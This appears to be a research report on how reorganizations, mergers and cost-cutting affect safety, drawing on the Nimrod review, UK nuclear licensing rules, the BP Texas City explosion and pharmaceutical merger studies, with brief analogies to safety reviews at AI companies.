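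The organization that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Haddon-Cave lists 20 initiatives in the ministry over this period, several of which changed or replaced earlier ones. Meanwhile, the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force and lost its full airworthiness audits and its Inspectorate of Flight Safety. A former senior officer told him that by 2004, if you were ambitious, you had to be "on top of your budget", whereas earlier you had to be on top of airworthiness.

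Responsibility also became harder to trace. The ministry moved from departments organized by function towards project teams, combined single-service bodies into larger ones, and handed more work to private companies. Haddon-Cave calls the resulting safety arrangements "complex, convoluted, confused". George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, had to keep old aircraft safe while cutting costs, supporting operations in two wars and keeping the aircraft flying longer than planned. He said he felt "abandoned". The ministry had removed a tier of senior officers above him from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness, so fewer people were checking how he carried out the responsibility he still formally held.

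The safety case for the Nimrod should have revealed the danger. Haddon-Cave said in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the ministry outsourced the safety case in 2004–5, and that the resulting mass of paperwork declared the aircraft safe while missing obvious risks. According to The Independent, his review described the procedures as "riddled with errors" and said the best chance to prevent the accident had been lost.

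Haddon-Cave linked these errors to the reorganizations. Baber and a colleague, Michael Eagles, were so busy delivering cuts and changes that they gave the safety case too little attention. Haddon-Cave thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. He also criticized by name two senior officers who had driven the changes as leaders of the logistics organization. A reviewer at an AI company who is distracted by a reorganization could also approve a poor safety case.

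Haddon-Cave called the organizational failures a "significant causal factor", but their effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. The Nimrods were already nearly 30 years old in 1998, their replacement was late, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for them. The ministry would have faced these difficulties even if it had never reorganized. Haddon-Cave also accepted that the way the ministry bought equipment was long overdue for reform.

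Some critics object to the starting date. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a website hostile to the review, claims that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of systemic failures going back to the mid-1980s. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, on the same site, adds that he contradicted earlier audits without saying so. The site defends officers he blamed and is not an independent authority. But if it is right about the 1980s, the system was already in poor condition before the reorganizations, and they would explain less of the accident.

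### Who has to assess a change, and who can stop it

HSE's guidance, written three years before the loss of the Nimrod, uses the Hickson and Welch fire as its example. The UK nuclear industry has a binding rule, condition 36, one of the 36 standard conditions in every nuclear site license, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The third text is INSAG-18, a 12-page report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003) describes it as written for directors, senior executives and senior regulators.

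| Text | Who assesses the change? | When? | Can a regulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's guidance | The employer, with a senior manager in charge | Before and during the change, and again afterwards | The guidance gives no such power |
| License condition 36 | The company that holds the license | Before the change, with monitoring and review afterwards | Yes. The company then needs consent to resume |
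| INSAG-18 | Directors and executives, with regulators reviewing the proposal | When the company proposes the change | Depends on national law |

HSE's guidance covers mergers, staff cuts and new reporting lines, among other changes. HSE asks companies to have independent experts challenge their plans and to be prepared to reverse a decision. Many effects of a reorganization may take six months to a year to appear, so HSE recommends a review then. The guidance is voluntary, but employers have a general legal duty to protect staff and the public.

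A chemical site with large quantities of dangerous substances must also revise its safety report if a reorganization could significantly affect its control of major accidents. HSE and the environmental regulators can prohibit a hazardous activity if they find serious deficiencies in the site's precautions, which may be enough to make the company reconsider the reorganization. Tait and Whitehead found in 2017 that railway operators had to apply a common European method of risk assessment to any significant organizational change.

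Condition 36, published in full in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *LC 36*, goes much further. The license holder must control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety", classify each change by its importance for safety and document why it is safe. ONR can ask to approve the company's procedure for this, and once approved, the procedure cannot be changed without ONR's permission. ONR can also halt the reorganization.

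The classification determines how closely anyone examines a change. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) offers four example categories:

- Category 1 includes mergers, sales of a licensed company, and changes that involve more than one division.
- Category 2 includes a large cut to a safety team, or a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities.
- Category 3 covers changes with a smaller possible effect, such as a slight reduction in the size of a team.
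- Category 4 covers changes with little or no effect on nuclear safety.

A company has to classify a change by the harm it could do if badly planned or carried out, so managers cannot put a merger in a low category just because they expect it to go well. They also should not split a large reorganization into several small ones to avoid scrutiny, a practice ONR calls "salami slicing". For significant changes, inspectors check that the proposal was ready in time to give ONR 20 working days' notice where notice was required.

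The rules apply to the board as well as the factory floor, and companies should consider the effects of a parent company's decisions. One of ONR's examples of a risky change is demoting the head of safety from the board or executive team. Replacing one person with another in the same role does not normally require this assessment, because a separate license condition covers the new person's competence.

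If a similar rule applied to AI companies, SpaceX's purchase of xAI would probably have fallen into category 1. Google's transfer of its evaluators to global affairs would have fallen into category 1 or 2. Google would have had to explain beforehand how the evaluators would keep their access to the developers' work, and a regulator could have delayed the transfer until it was satisfied with the explanation.

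Regulators have reasons not to examine every change this closely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) warns that doing so would waste time and interfere with a company's management. It could also delay changes that make a site safer. The report instead favors an agreement between the company and the regulator on which changes need scrutiny, and notes that some regulators may insist on approving the major ones.

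### What accident inquiries cannot see

Inquiries work backward from an accident. An investigator who asks what changed before a fire will nearly always find something, because large companies change constantly. Nobody holds an inquiry into a company that reorganized and then ran safely. An inquiry can therefore show how a reorganization contributed to one accident, but not how often reorganizations lead to accidents.

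Counting reorganizations in accident reports doesn't show whether reorganized plants have accidents more often, because the count leaves out plants that reorganized without an accident. Suppose ten of 1,000 plants have a serious accident, and six of those ten had recently reorganized. If 600 of the 1,000 plants had reorganized, the accident rate was 1% both among them and among the other 400, so reorganizing made no difference. If only 200 had reorganized, the same ten reports would mean a rate of 3% among them and 0.5% among the other 800, a sixfold difference.

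Tait and Whitehead describe six accidents, including Tokaimura and the Nimrod, and say that all involved failures in managing organizational change. The list is weak evidence because they chose the accidents to illustrate such failures. They also include the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where the change they emphasize was a system of temporary promotions to cover for absent staff. With a definition that broad, one could find an organizational change before almost any accident.

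Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. Three months before the Castleford fire, a senior technologist at Hickson and Welch wrote that the company was "within five years of a major accident" in the distillation system, but he was worried about different vessels from the one that caught fire. Companies receive many warnings, and investigators quote the one that came closest to what happened.

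However, people recorded some of the evidence before the accidents, so it cannot be a product of hindsight. A team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned in July 1998 of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". At Hickson and Welch, area managers had complained before anyone was hurt. The complaints show that the strain was visible at the time, although they do not prove that reorganization caused either accident.

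It is also hard to count the reorganizations that ended well. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that some harmful effects take a long time to appear and become mixed up with those of later changes. A plant that has run safely for two years after losing its best engineers may not yet have had a problem that required them. Other reorganizations improve safety, for example by making clear who is responsible for what, and accident inquiries will also leave out nearly all of these.

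The objection therefore weakens claims about how dangerous reorganizations are more than it weakens the duty to assess them. An assessment can be worthwhile even when very few reorganizations do any harm, if it takes a few weeks and might prevent an accident that could kill many people. But the time matters more when the assessment delays an improvement or when a company has to assess hundreds of minor changes, which is why the classification is important.

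Condition 36 could also help fill the gap in the evidence. ONR expects nuclear companies to keep a register of organizational changes and to review significant ones afterwards, whether or not anything went wrong. Researchers with access to these registers could compare the safety records of sites that reorganized with those of similar sites that did not.

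## Did the BP-Amoco merger contribute to the Texas City explosion?

The merger of the oil companies BP and Amoco probably made the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery more likely. The merger sped up cost-cutting and broke up the department that worked to prevent major accidents. But some of the most dangerous equipment at the refinery dated from the 1950s, and Amoco had passed up several chances to make it safe before the merger.

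Amoco owned the Texas City refinery until it merged with BP in early 1999 and BP took over. The explosion on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). CSB investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including BP's audits and budget plans.

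### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that made high-octane ingredients for gasoline. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. They pumped liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The operator at the control board had closed the outlet valve because he believed he had been told not to send the heavier product to storage.

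The tower's level gauge worked only in the bottom nine feet. Nobody had calibrated it for the density of the hot liquid, so its reading fell while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid, when the actual level was 158 feet. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but a second, independent alarm never sounded. Staff could not check the level by eye either, because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

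The liquid expanded as it heated and spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower. The pipe ran down the outside to three safety valves, and the weight of the liquid forced them open. About 51,900 gallons flowed out, most of it into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency discharges. The drum was too small, and its stack was open to the air instead of leading to a flare, which would have burned the vapors off safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

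All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. They were not needed for the startup. BP's practice was to hold a safety review before such a startup and confirm that nonessential people had left the area, but nobody held the review.

The operators' mistakes were partly habits. Too little liquid in the tower could damage a furnace, so they preferred to overfill it, and in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000 they had filled it beyond the gauge's range. Supervisors knew the gauge was faulty but put off the repair to stay on schedule. The operators were probably tired from working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The only supervisor on the shift who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with his experience replaced him.

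### What happened to Amoco's safety department

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, as distinct from everyday injuries to workers. Amoco had a central process safety group that wrote detailed standards and reported to the senior vice president in charge of the oil business. After the merger, BP dismantled Amoco's central safety organization and delegated most of its work to the business segments. Voluntary committees replaced the organization and mostly shared good practice informally. The change saved money, but the process safety staff no longer reported to senior refining executives.

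The old Amoco refineries kept using Amoco's engineering standards, which nobody updated, and an Amoco workbook for deciding where it was safe to put buildings. In September 2004, a team at Texas City reviewed a plan to place a large trailer near the blowdown drum. The trailer was within 350 feet of hazardous equipment, so the team had to analyze the location with the workbook. None of its members had been trained to do this, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers followed without any review, and 12 people later died in the large one. CSB does not trace the lack of training to the merger, but the case shows that a safety procedure can remain in force after the people who understood it are gone.

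BP kept reorganizing Texas City after the merger. In 2001, it combined the refinery with four chemical plants and moved the process safety staff into a department that all five shared, so they no longer reported directly to the refinery's leader. BP dissolved the combined organization in 2004 and moved the safety staff to another department. The refinery had nine managers between 1997 and the explosion, five of them from 2001 to 2003.

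BP's policy required it to manage organizational changes so that operations stayed safe, and Texas City's rules called for a formal safety review of changes in staffing and organization. Managers discussed the larger changes but generally skipped the formal review. They did review the effect of giving control board operators more work, but did not act effectively on what they learned. Merritt (2007), who chaired the CSB, testified to Congress that the one remaining board operator had been responsible for a third unit since 2001. A staffing assessment had recommended a second operator whenever the isomerization unit, where the accident happened, was starting up, but there was only one on the day of the explosion.

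### The two 25 percent targets

In 1999, BP's chief executive told the merged company's business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one refinery refused to make the full cut because he thought it unsafe after years of earlier cuts. Texas City reduced its fixed costs by about 23% in a single year, close to the target. It cut back on maintenance and inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. By 2005, its central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

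But Amoco had also been cutting costs before the merger. A study that BP ordered in 2002 found that the refinery's fixed costs fell 52% between 1992 and 1999. If they were 100 in 1992, they were about 62 in 1998 and 48 in 1999, after that year's 23% cut. Amoco would then have cut costs by 7% to 8% a year for six years, and the merged company would have cut them about three times as fast in 1999. The calculation is rough, because the 23% is adjusted for inflation and the 52% may not be, but it suggests that the merger sped up an existing policy. An independent Amoco would probably have kept cutting, but perhaps more slowly.

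In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut, this time from the 2005 budget. The head of the Texas City refinery objected and won back less than half of it. The new budget had been in force for less than three months when the tower overflowed, so it can't explain a gauge glass that had been dirty for years or a trailer that contractors had occupied since November 2004. The cut is better evidence of the executives' priorities, because they asked for it in a year when three workers died at the refinery.

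Spending figures alone can also mislead, because a plant that neglects maintenance for long enough can end up spending more on it. The refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so the rise does not rule out underfunding by BP. Merritt testified that most of the extra spending between 2000 and 2004 went to environmental projects and emergencies.

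### Warnings before the explosion

After the head of the refinery asked for the "brutal facts" about safety there, the Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and interviewed 112. Employees described pressure to put production and budgets first, and the consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Telos reported its findings in January 2005, two months before the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

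When managers asked what made safety so difficult at Texas City, the consultants replied that they had never seen so many changes of leadership and organization in so short a time. Safety initiatives ended when the leaders who had started them left. Managers also found it more acceptable to save money on equipment maintenance because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". A manager who expects to leave in a year has little to gain from a repair that can wait for two. This accountability problem can arise even if every manager is competent and the budget stays the same.

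The head of the refinery accepted the findings and summarized them for his supervisors on March 17, six days before the explosion. He also told them that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever. He based this on the injury rate, which was low. Senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because the injury rate had improved.

Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other unintended releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the share of process safety tasks that staff finished on time fell from 95% to 79%. The process safety manager noted that the share had fallen since 2003, when the company stopped counting these tasks towards bonuses. Half of the bonus now depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which the company measured only by the injury rate. AI companies could make a similar mistake if they assumed that a model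 that gave fewer offensive answers was also less useful for building weapons.

### The Baker Panel and BP's other refineries

At the CSB's urging, BP appointed an independent panel in 2005 under James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported serious process safety failings at all five of BP's U.S. refineries. It concluded that the company's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" who could not influence strategic decisions. BP relied too heavily on injury rates, and its board had not made sure that the refineries had an effective system for managing process safety.

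The result for all five refineries helps separate BP's influence from Amoco's. BP had only one refinery in North America in 1998 and acquired the other four by merging with Amoco and then buying another oil company, ARCO. If Amoco's neglect had been the whole problem, the refineries Amoco never owned should have been in better order. However, the panel was not asked to find the causes of the explosion, and its conclusion doesn't show what condition the refineries were in before BP acquired them.

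BP's process safety was also weak outside the former Amoco sites. After accidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, British investigators concluded that the company lacked a strong and consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. BP had introduced its main safety policy, which left much to individual sites, in 1997, before the merger. The merger therefore brought Texas City under an approach with serious faults and removed a central group that might have compensated for them.

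### The blowdown drum that both companies kept

Amoco's own safety standard banned new blowdown systems that vented to the air, and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major changes. But the company did not follow the standard at Texas City, even while it still had a central process safety group:

- In 1992, its planners decided against separate funding to replace such systems, because regulators seemed unlikely to require it.
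- The same year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, cited the refinery for a similar system in another unit. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement in 1994.
- Amoco then turned down a $400 million project that would have replaced all of the refinery's blowdown stacks with flares, among other improvements.
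- In 1997, it replaced the drum and stack that would later overflow with similar equipment.

BP had its own chance to connect the isomerization unit to a flare in early 2002, when engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough for both. Leaving out the isomerization unit would save $150,000. The refinery manager told staff to stick to the approved project and "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Another team considered a flare later that year, but after the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, BP narrowed it to meeting limits on benzene waste.

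The merger changed who made these decisions but not the result. Amoco's central group may have had more influence than the voluntary committees that followed it, but it hadn't been able to get Amoco to follow the standard. Restoring the old structure would therefore not necessarily have led the company to remove the drum.

| Factor | Before the merger | After the merger | Probable effect of the merger |
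|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety leadership | Central group under a senior vice president | Dispersed staff and voluntary committees | Created the gap |
| Cost-cutting | Cuts over several years | About 23% in 1999; another target for 2005 | Worsened |
| Changes of manager and structure | Count of managers begins only in 1997 | Five managers in 2001–2003; site merged and split again | Probably worsened |
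| Location of trailers | Amoco's workbook | Same workbook, but reviewers untrained in using it | Unclear |
| Overfilling at startup | No figures for earlier startups | Level beyond the gauge's range in 15 of 19 startups | Unknown |
| Blowdown drum | Amoco kept it | BP kept it | Left alone |

The CSB concluded in its final report that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its changes to staff, policy and organization. The CSB's board approved the report 5–0. BP said it disagreed with parts of the report but did not elaborate, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007).

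The conclusion is plausible, especially for staffing and training. Careful reviewers in 1999 could have asked who would train the operators once most of the trainers had gone. But a review only helps if managers act on it, and BP failed to act properly on its review of the board operators' work. It's also hard to blame the merger for everything BP did in the next six years. By 2002, a new director had called the refinery's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline", and a study had warned of a possible major accident. From then on, BP's leaders knew enough to treat the refinery as dangerous, whatever problems they had inherited from Amoco.

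### Why U.S. rules did not require a safety review

Since 1992, OSHA's process safety rule has required companies to review the effects of changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities before making them. The rule does not mention mergers or budgets, so BP could reorganize its whole safety department without an explicit duty to assess the result. Nuclear operators in the United Kingdom do have such a duty. In the United States, a survey published in 2002 found that only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organizational changes in their review programs.

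In March 2007, the CSB recommended that OSHA amend its rule to cover mergers and other major reorganizations, changes in the number or experience of staff, and policy changes such as budget cuts, where these may affect process safety.

OSHA replied that its rule already covered such changes where they affected a hazardous process. For example, a company that cuts operators until those who remain can no longer follow the existing procedures must review the change and, if necessary, rewrite the procedures (OSHA, 2009). A large cut to a maintenance budget could also require a review. The law firm Fisher Phillips' article *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* also lists mergers and reorganizations as possible triggers for a review. Its writer guessed that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers had read OSHA's memorandum.

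OSHA's interpretation and CSB's amendment differ most when a reorganization has no immediate effect on the plant. BP could disperse Amoco's process safety group without changing a pump or an operating procedure at Texas City, so it could have argued that OSHA's interpretation required no review. CSB's amendment would have mentioned reorganizations explicitly. A rule for AI companies with the same gap as OSHA's interpretation might not cover Google's transfer of its evaluators, which by itself changed neither a model nor a test.

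CSB rejected OSHA's answer in July 2013. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) gives two reasons: a memorandum is much less permanent than an amended rule, and it might not survive a challenge in court. A company could argue that the rule had not given it fair warning and that OSHA had in effect written a new rule without following the proper procedure.

OSHA did more about inspections. Before the explosion, it had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City in 20 years, in 1998. Afterwards it fined BP $21 million, a record at the time, and began a national program of refinery inspections. According to CSB, federal inspectors visited 61 refineries between June 2007 and 2013 and issued 1,288 citations, 963 of them under the process safety rule. CSB accepted the program as an adequate response to a separate recommendation. Inspectors can find a broken alarm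 or an overdue repair, but without an explicit rule they will find it harder to object to the merger or budget cut behind it.

Some local authorities have addressed the gap. Contra Costa Health, a county agency in California, gives chemical plants guidance on mergers, acquisitions and downsizing in *Management of Organizational Change* (2024). OSHA also considered amending the national rule, which CSB welcomed, according to the trade publication ISHN. OSHA was still taking comments on modernizing the rule in November 2022, when CSB (2022) wrote to it about gaps in the rule's coverage of storage tanks.

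In March 2025, CSB (2025) published a digest of its investigation for the 20th anniversary of the explosion. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) reported that the digest criticized OSHA for failing to respond adequately to CSB's recommendation on organizational change. Of the 26 recommendations that CSB had made after the explosion, this was the only one still open.

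## What do drug company mergers show about combining research organizations?

Drug companies that merge tend to produce fewer patents afterwards than similar companies that stay independent, and many of the acquired company's scientists leave or stop inventing. This evidence covers hundreds of mergers, so it can show a pattern that a single case such as Texas City cannot. But it is mostly about how much research a company produces, and does not show whether merged companies make worse safety decisions.

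### Why drug research is a useful comparison

A new drug, like a new AI model, has to get through several decisions before the public can use it. Scientists first screen compounds in the laboratory and test the promising ones in animals. Only about one in 5,000 to 10,000 screened compounds reaches human trials, according to *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026). Phase I trials test the drug's safety and dosage in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for benefits in patients, and Phase III trials measure benefits and side effects in a much larger group. The company can stop the project at any of these stages.

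Drug development takes so long that a project can easily change owners before it is finished. Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025) found in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?* that only 4% of diabetes drug projects succeeded, after an average of 14 years. U.S. regulators require companies to disclose the milestones of their trials, which lets outsiders follow a project from one owner to the next, but they cannot follow an unfinished safety review at an AI company in the same way.

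Research output is also fairly easy to count, because drug companies usually apply for a patent on a promising compound before they test it in people. Patent counts therefore measure laboratory discoveries, but they don't show whether the drugs later proved safe or effective.

Drug company mergers are common and often disrupt research. Ornaghi and Cassi studied 513 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015, 63 of them worth more than €5 billion. They mention that after Glaxo took over Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff, and lost more talent than it had expected.

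### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a company obtained 100 patents in the three years before a merger and 80 in the three years after it, while a similar company that did not merge went from 100 to 90. The merger may not explain the first company's whole decline, since patents could have become harder to obtain for everyone.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a reorganized group with the change in a similar group that was not reorganized. Here, patents fell from 100 to 80 in the merged group and from 100 to 90 in the comparison group, so the merger reduced patents by an estimated ten: (80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10.

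The method assumes that without the merger, both companies' patent counts would have fallen by the same number. If the merged company's best research program had already failed, its count might have dropped to 80 anyway, and the merger would have had no effect. The estimate can also be too low. If the merger discouraged the other company from doing research, and that company would otherwise have obtained 95 patents, the merger reduced the merged company's count by 15.

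### Patents and spending after large mergers

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared large drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 with others that did not. It covers 27 mergers, including Pfizer's takeover of Warner-Lambert and Astra's merger with Zeneca. According to Ornaghi and Cassi's summary of the results, patents fell by 10% to 20% and research spending by 5% to 10% in the three years after a merger.

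An earlier version, Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation* (2006), gives the effects year by year. Research spending at merged companies grew about 5 percentage points more slowly than at other companies in the year of the merger, and about 4, 6 and 8 points more slowly in the next three years. If the merged companies had only closed duplicate laboratories, most of the savings would probably have come early. The patent figures are more erratic, with clear falls in the year of the merger and three years later.

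Ornaghi also tested whether the two research teams had learned from each other. If they had, patents that built on both companies' earlier work should have been especially important, but later patents cited them no more often than they cited other patents. In the working paper, mergers between companies with similar research had worse results than other mergers. The published version claims only that similarity did not lead to better results. Either finding should worry managers who expect to gain the most from combining teams that do similar work.

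A study of European mergers found larger declines. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, matched merging companies with similar ones that did not merge. According to Ornaghi and Cassi, the study covers 65 mergers between 1991 and 2007, and patents fell by about 30% and research spending by about 20% after the mergers.

Haucap and colleagues found that rivals cut back too. Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers* puts their decline at more than 20% within four years. Stiebale told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Is industry consolidation stifling pharma innovation?*, 2016) that a decline at the merged company alone could reflect the efficient removal of duplicate research, but the results for rivals pointed to weaker competition.

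The percentages from drug company mergers are of limited use in predicting what happens at AI companies, because a merger of two drug companies both disrupts their laboratories and removes a competitor. Google Brain and DeepMind already had the same owner when Google combined them, so their merger could disrupt research without removing a competitor. The 30% drop in output in the European study therefore can't be assumed to apply to Google DeepMind.

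Not every study found a decline in research spending. In *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries*, Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007) examined 383 companies between 1988 and 2001. After adjusting for how likely each company was to merge, they found that research spending, sales, staff and market value changed similarly at large companies that merged and those that did not. Small companies that merged increased their research spending more slowly than those that did not. Danzon and colleagues suggest that the cost of combining the two businesses may have left less cash for research.

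Timing may partly explain the difference from Ornaghi's results. Ornaghi points out that an earlier version of their study measured changes only from the year after the merger, so it would miss any immediate cuts. The results for large companies also concern money and staff rather than discoveries. A laboratory can keep its budget and still produce less if its scientists spend a year learning to work together.

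### Companies in trouble merge more often

Drug companies that merge are often already in trouble. Danzon and colleagues found that large companies tended to merge when patents on their drugs were about to expire and they had too few new drugs to replace them. Small companies often sold themselves because they were short of money. Many of these companies would have cut jobs and research even if they had stayed independent, so simply comparing them with companies that didn't merge would overstate the cuts caused by merging.

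One remedy is a propensity score, an estimate of how likely a company is to merge, based on what is known beforehand. Suppose companies whose best-selling drug is about to lose its patent have a 30% chance of merging, and other companies have a 5% chance. A fair comparison looks at merged and unmerged companies within the first group, since both are about to lose the same kind of income. Danzon and colleagues, Haucap and colleagues and the published version of Ornaghi's study all use propensity scores.

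The score can include only what researchers can observe. Executives may know that an important project is failing before any patent or financial statement shows it, and may seek a merger for that reason. Ornaghi replies that research is too unpredictable for companies to foresee such a decline reliably. He also found that before merging, the companies in his sample spent about the same share of revenue on research as companies that did not merge, and obtained about as many patents per dollar of research spending. This suggests that their research was not already doing worse, though he accepts that their sales and staff might have shrunk even without a merger.

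Selection can also make mergers look better than they are, because buyers look for drugs that are likely to succeed. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025), published by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, criticizes earlier work for relying on measures such as patents and research spending, which are only indirectly related to what patients receive. It examines drug launches instead, and starts from a large positive association between mergers and launches. Launches are a better measure of what patients receive, but buying a drug that has already done well in trials may add little to its chances of launch.

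### Projects that stop after an acquisition

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) argue in *Killer Acquisitions* that a company with a drug on the market may buy a smaller company just to end work on a competing drug. An earlier draft covered more than 35,000 drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2020 that acquired projects had a 23.4% lower development rate when they overlapped with the buyer's own drugs. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions were killer acquisitions.

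Comparing overlapping with non-overlapping projects deals with part of the selection problem, because we would expect a buyer in general difficulty to neglect all its acquired projects. Development of overlapping projects also fell most where the buyer had little competition or many years left on its patent, and so had the most to lose from a new drug. An AI company that merges two of its own divisions may likewise have reasons to drop one of two competing models. It has no comparable profit motive for dropping one of two sets of safety tests, so the more relevant danger for safety work is that nobody continues it.

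Malek and colleagues followed 1,345 diabetes drug projects between 1997 and 2017 and compared the 144 that changed owners with the rest. Acquired projects were more likely to end, less likely to reach the next phase and less likely to lead to new patents. The results were particularly poor when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own.

The exception was projects whose buyer already sold diabetes drugs and had projects of its own that used similar technology and worked in the body in the same way. These acquired projects were less likely to end than if nobody had bought them, and they led to more new patents than projects in other acquisitions. The buyers were not the market leaders, which may have given them less reason to stop a competing drug. The findings suggest that interrupted work has the best chance of success when the people who inherit it already understand it. By the same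 reasoning, a half-finished test of a model's biological abilities would be safer with a team that runs similar tests than with a department new to the subject.

The exception may not contradict Ornaghi's result for companies with similar research, because the two studies cover different kinds of deal. Malek and colleagues left out mergers of two large companies. When two whole companies do similar work, managers can find many duplicate jobs to cut, but a buyer that acquires one familiar project may need the people who know it. The exception is also based on few cases, because only 67 of the 157 changes of ownership involved a buyer with diabetes research.

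Their measure of termination also has a weakness. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a project, so Malek and colleagues counted a project as terminated if it had stayed in one phase for an unusually long time. A project that a merger only delayed could therefore be counted as terminated. This distinction matters for a safety review, because a late result is still useful if the company waits for it before releasing the model.

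### The scientists who leave or stop inventing

Ornaghi and Cassi used patents to trace the careers of 311,358 inventors. If an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, they counted her as having left. If she had no further patents, they counted her as an "exit", although she might have retired, changed careers or stayed in her job without inventing anything new.

Acquisitions raised the rate of exits by 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the time window. Inventors at acquired companies were also 12.2 to 18.9 points more likely to move to another company. Productive inventors are normally much less likely than their colleagues to stop patenting, but this difference disappeared around an acquisition. Several senior researchers left Google in 2026, and the drug company findings suggest that managers at AI companies shouldn't assume a reorganization will drive out only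 the weakest staff.

Even the inventors who kept working produced less. Ornaghi and Cassi matched each of them with two inventors who had started at the same time and been equally productive, but who worked at companies that had not been acquired. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their figures for the next five years.

| Inventors from acquired companies | Their patents | Patents of similar inventors | Difference |
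|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to another company | 1.51 | 3.72 | 59% fewer |
| Stayed, but did not work with the buyer's inventors | 1.66 | 3.73 | 55% fewer |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 4.43 | 4.54 | 2% fewer |

Ornaghi and Cassi give a smaller loss of about 30% for the inventors who moved, because their total also includes patents from before the acquisition. They estimate that those who stopped account for about two lost patents each over three years. The estimate assumes that these inventors would have remained as active as their matches, though some would surely have stopped anyway.

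The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result. Inventors who worked with their new colleagues lost almost no productivity, and the difference over five years is too small to distinguish from chance. But they had been more productive than the others before the acquisition, and the buyer may have chosen them for the most promising projects, so telling the remaining staff to collaborate might not have the same effect.

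It is hard to attribute every departure to the acquisition, because a patent shows where an inventor worked when she applied for it but not when she changed jobs. Some of those who left may have gone before the deal. The inventors who moved were also compared with matched inventors who had stayed where they were, so part of the 59% could be an ordinary effect of changing jobs, which would have occurred without any merger.

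The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ornaghi and Cassi's estimates changed little when they added information about companies' finances, which they could do for only about a quarter of the sample. When they also matched inventors on that information, one estimate of the rise in exits went from about 9 to 37 percentage points, and another from 14 to 17.

Most other studies also find that acquisitions increase departures. Ornaghi and Cassi cite work by Verginer and Riccaboni on biotechnology companies, which used difference-in-differences and found 13.5% more turnover among inventors and a 35% fall in their patents. They also cite an exception, a 2007 study by Hussinger, which found that key inventors at acquired companies were more likely to stay. Ornaghi and Cassi themselves found fewer departures than Cunningham and colleagues, who reported that 78% of inventors moved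 to other companies after an acquisition. Ornaghi and Cassi consider that figure improbably high and attribute it to a selective sample.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi | Large merged companies with others, in the published version chosen partly by propensity score | Executives may have known of research failures that the data do not show |
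| Danzon and colleagues | Companies about equally likely to merge | Early cuts may be missing from the results |
| Haucap and colleagues | Merged companies with similar unmerged ones | The mergers also weakened competition |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's drugs and those that did not | Overlapping projects may differ in other ways |
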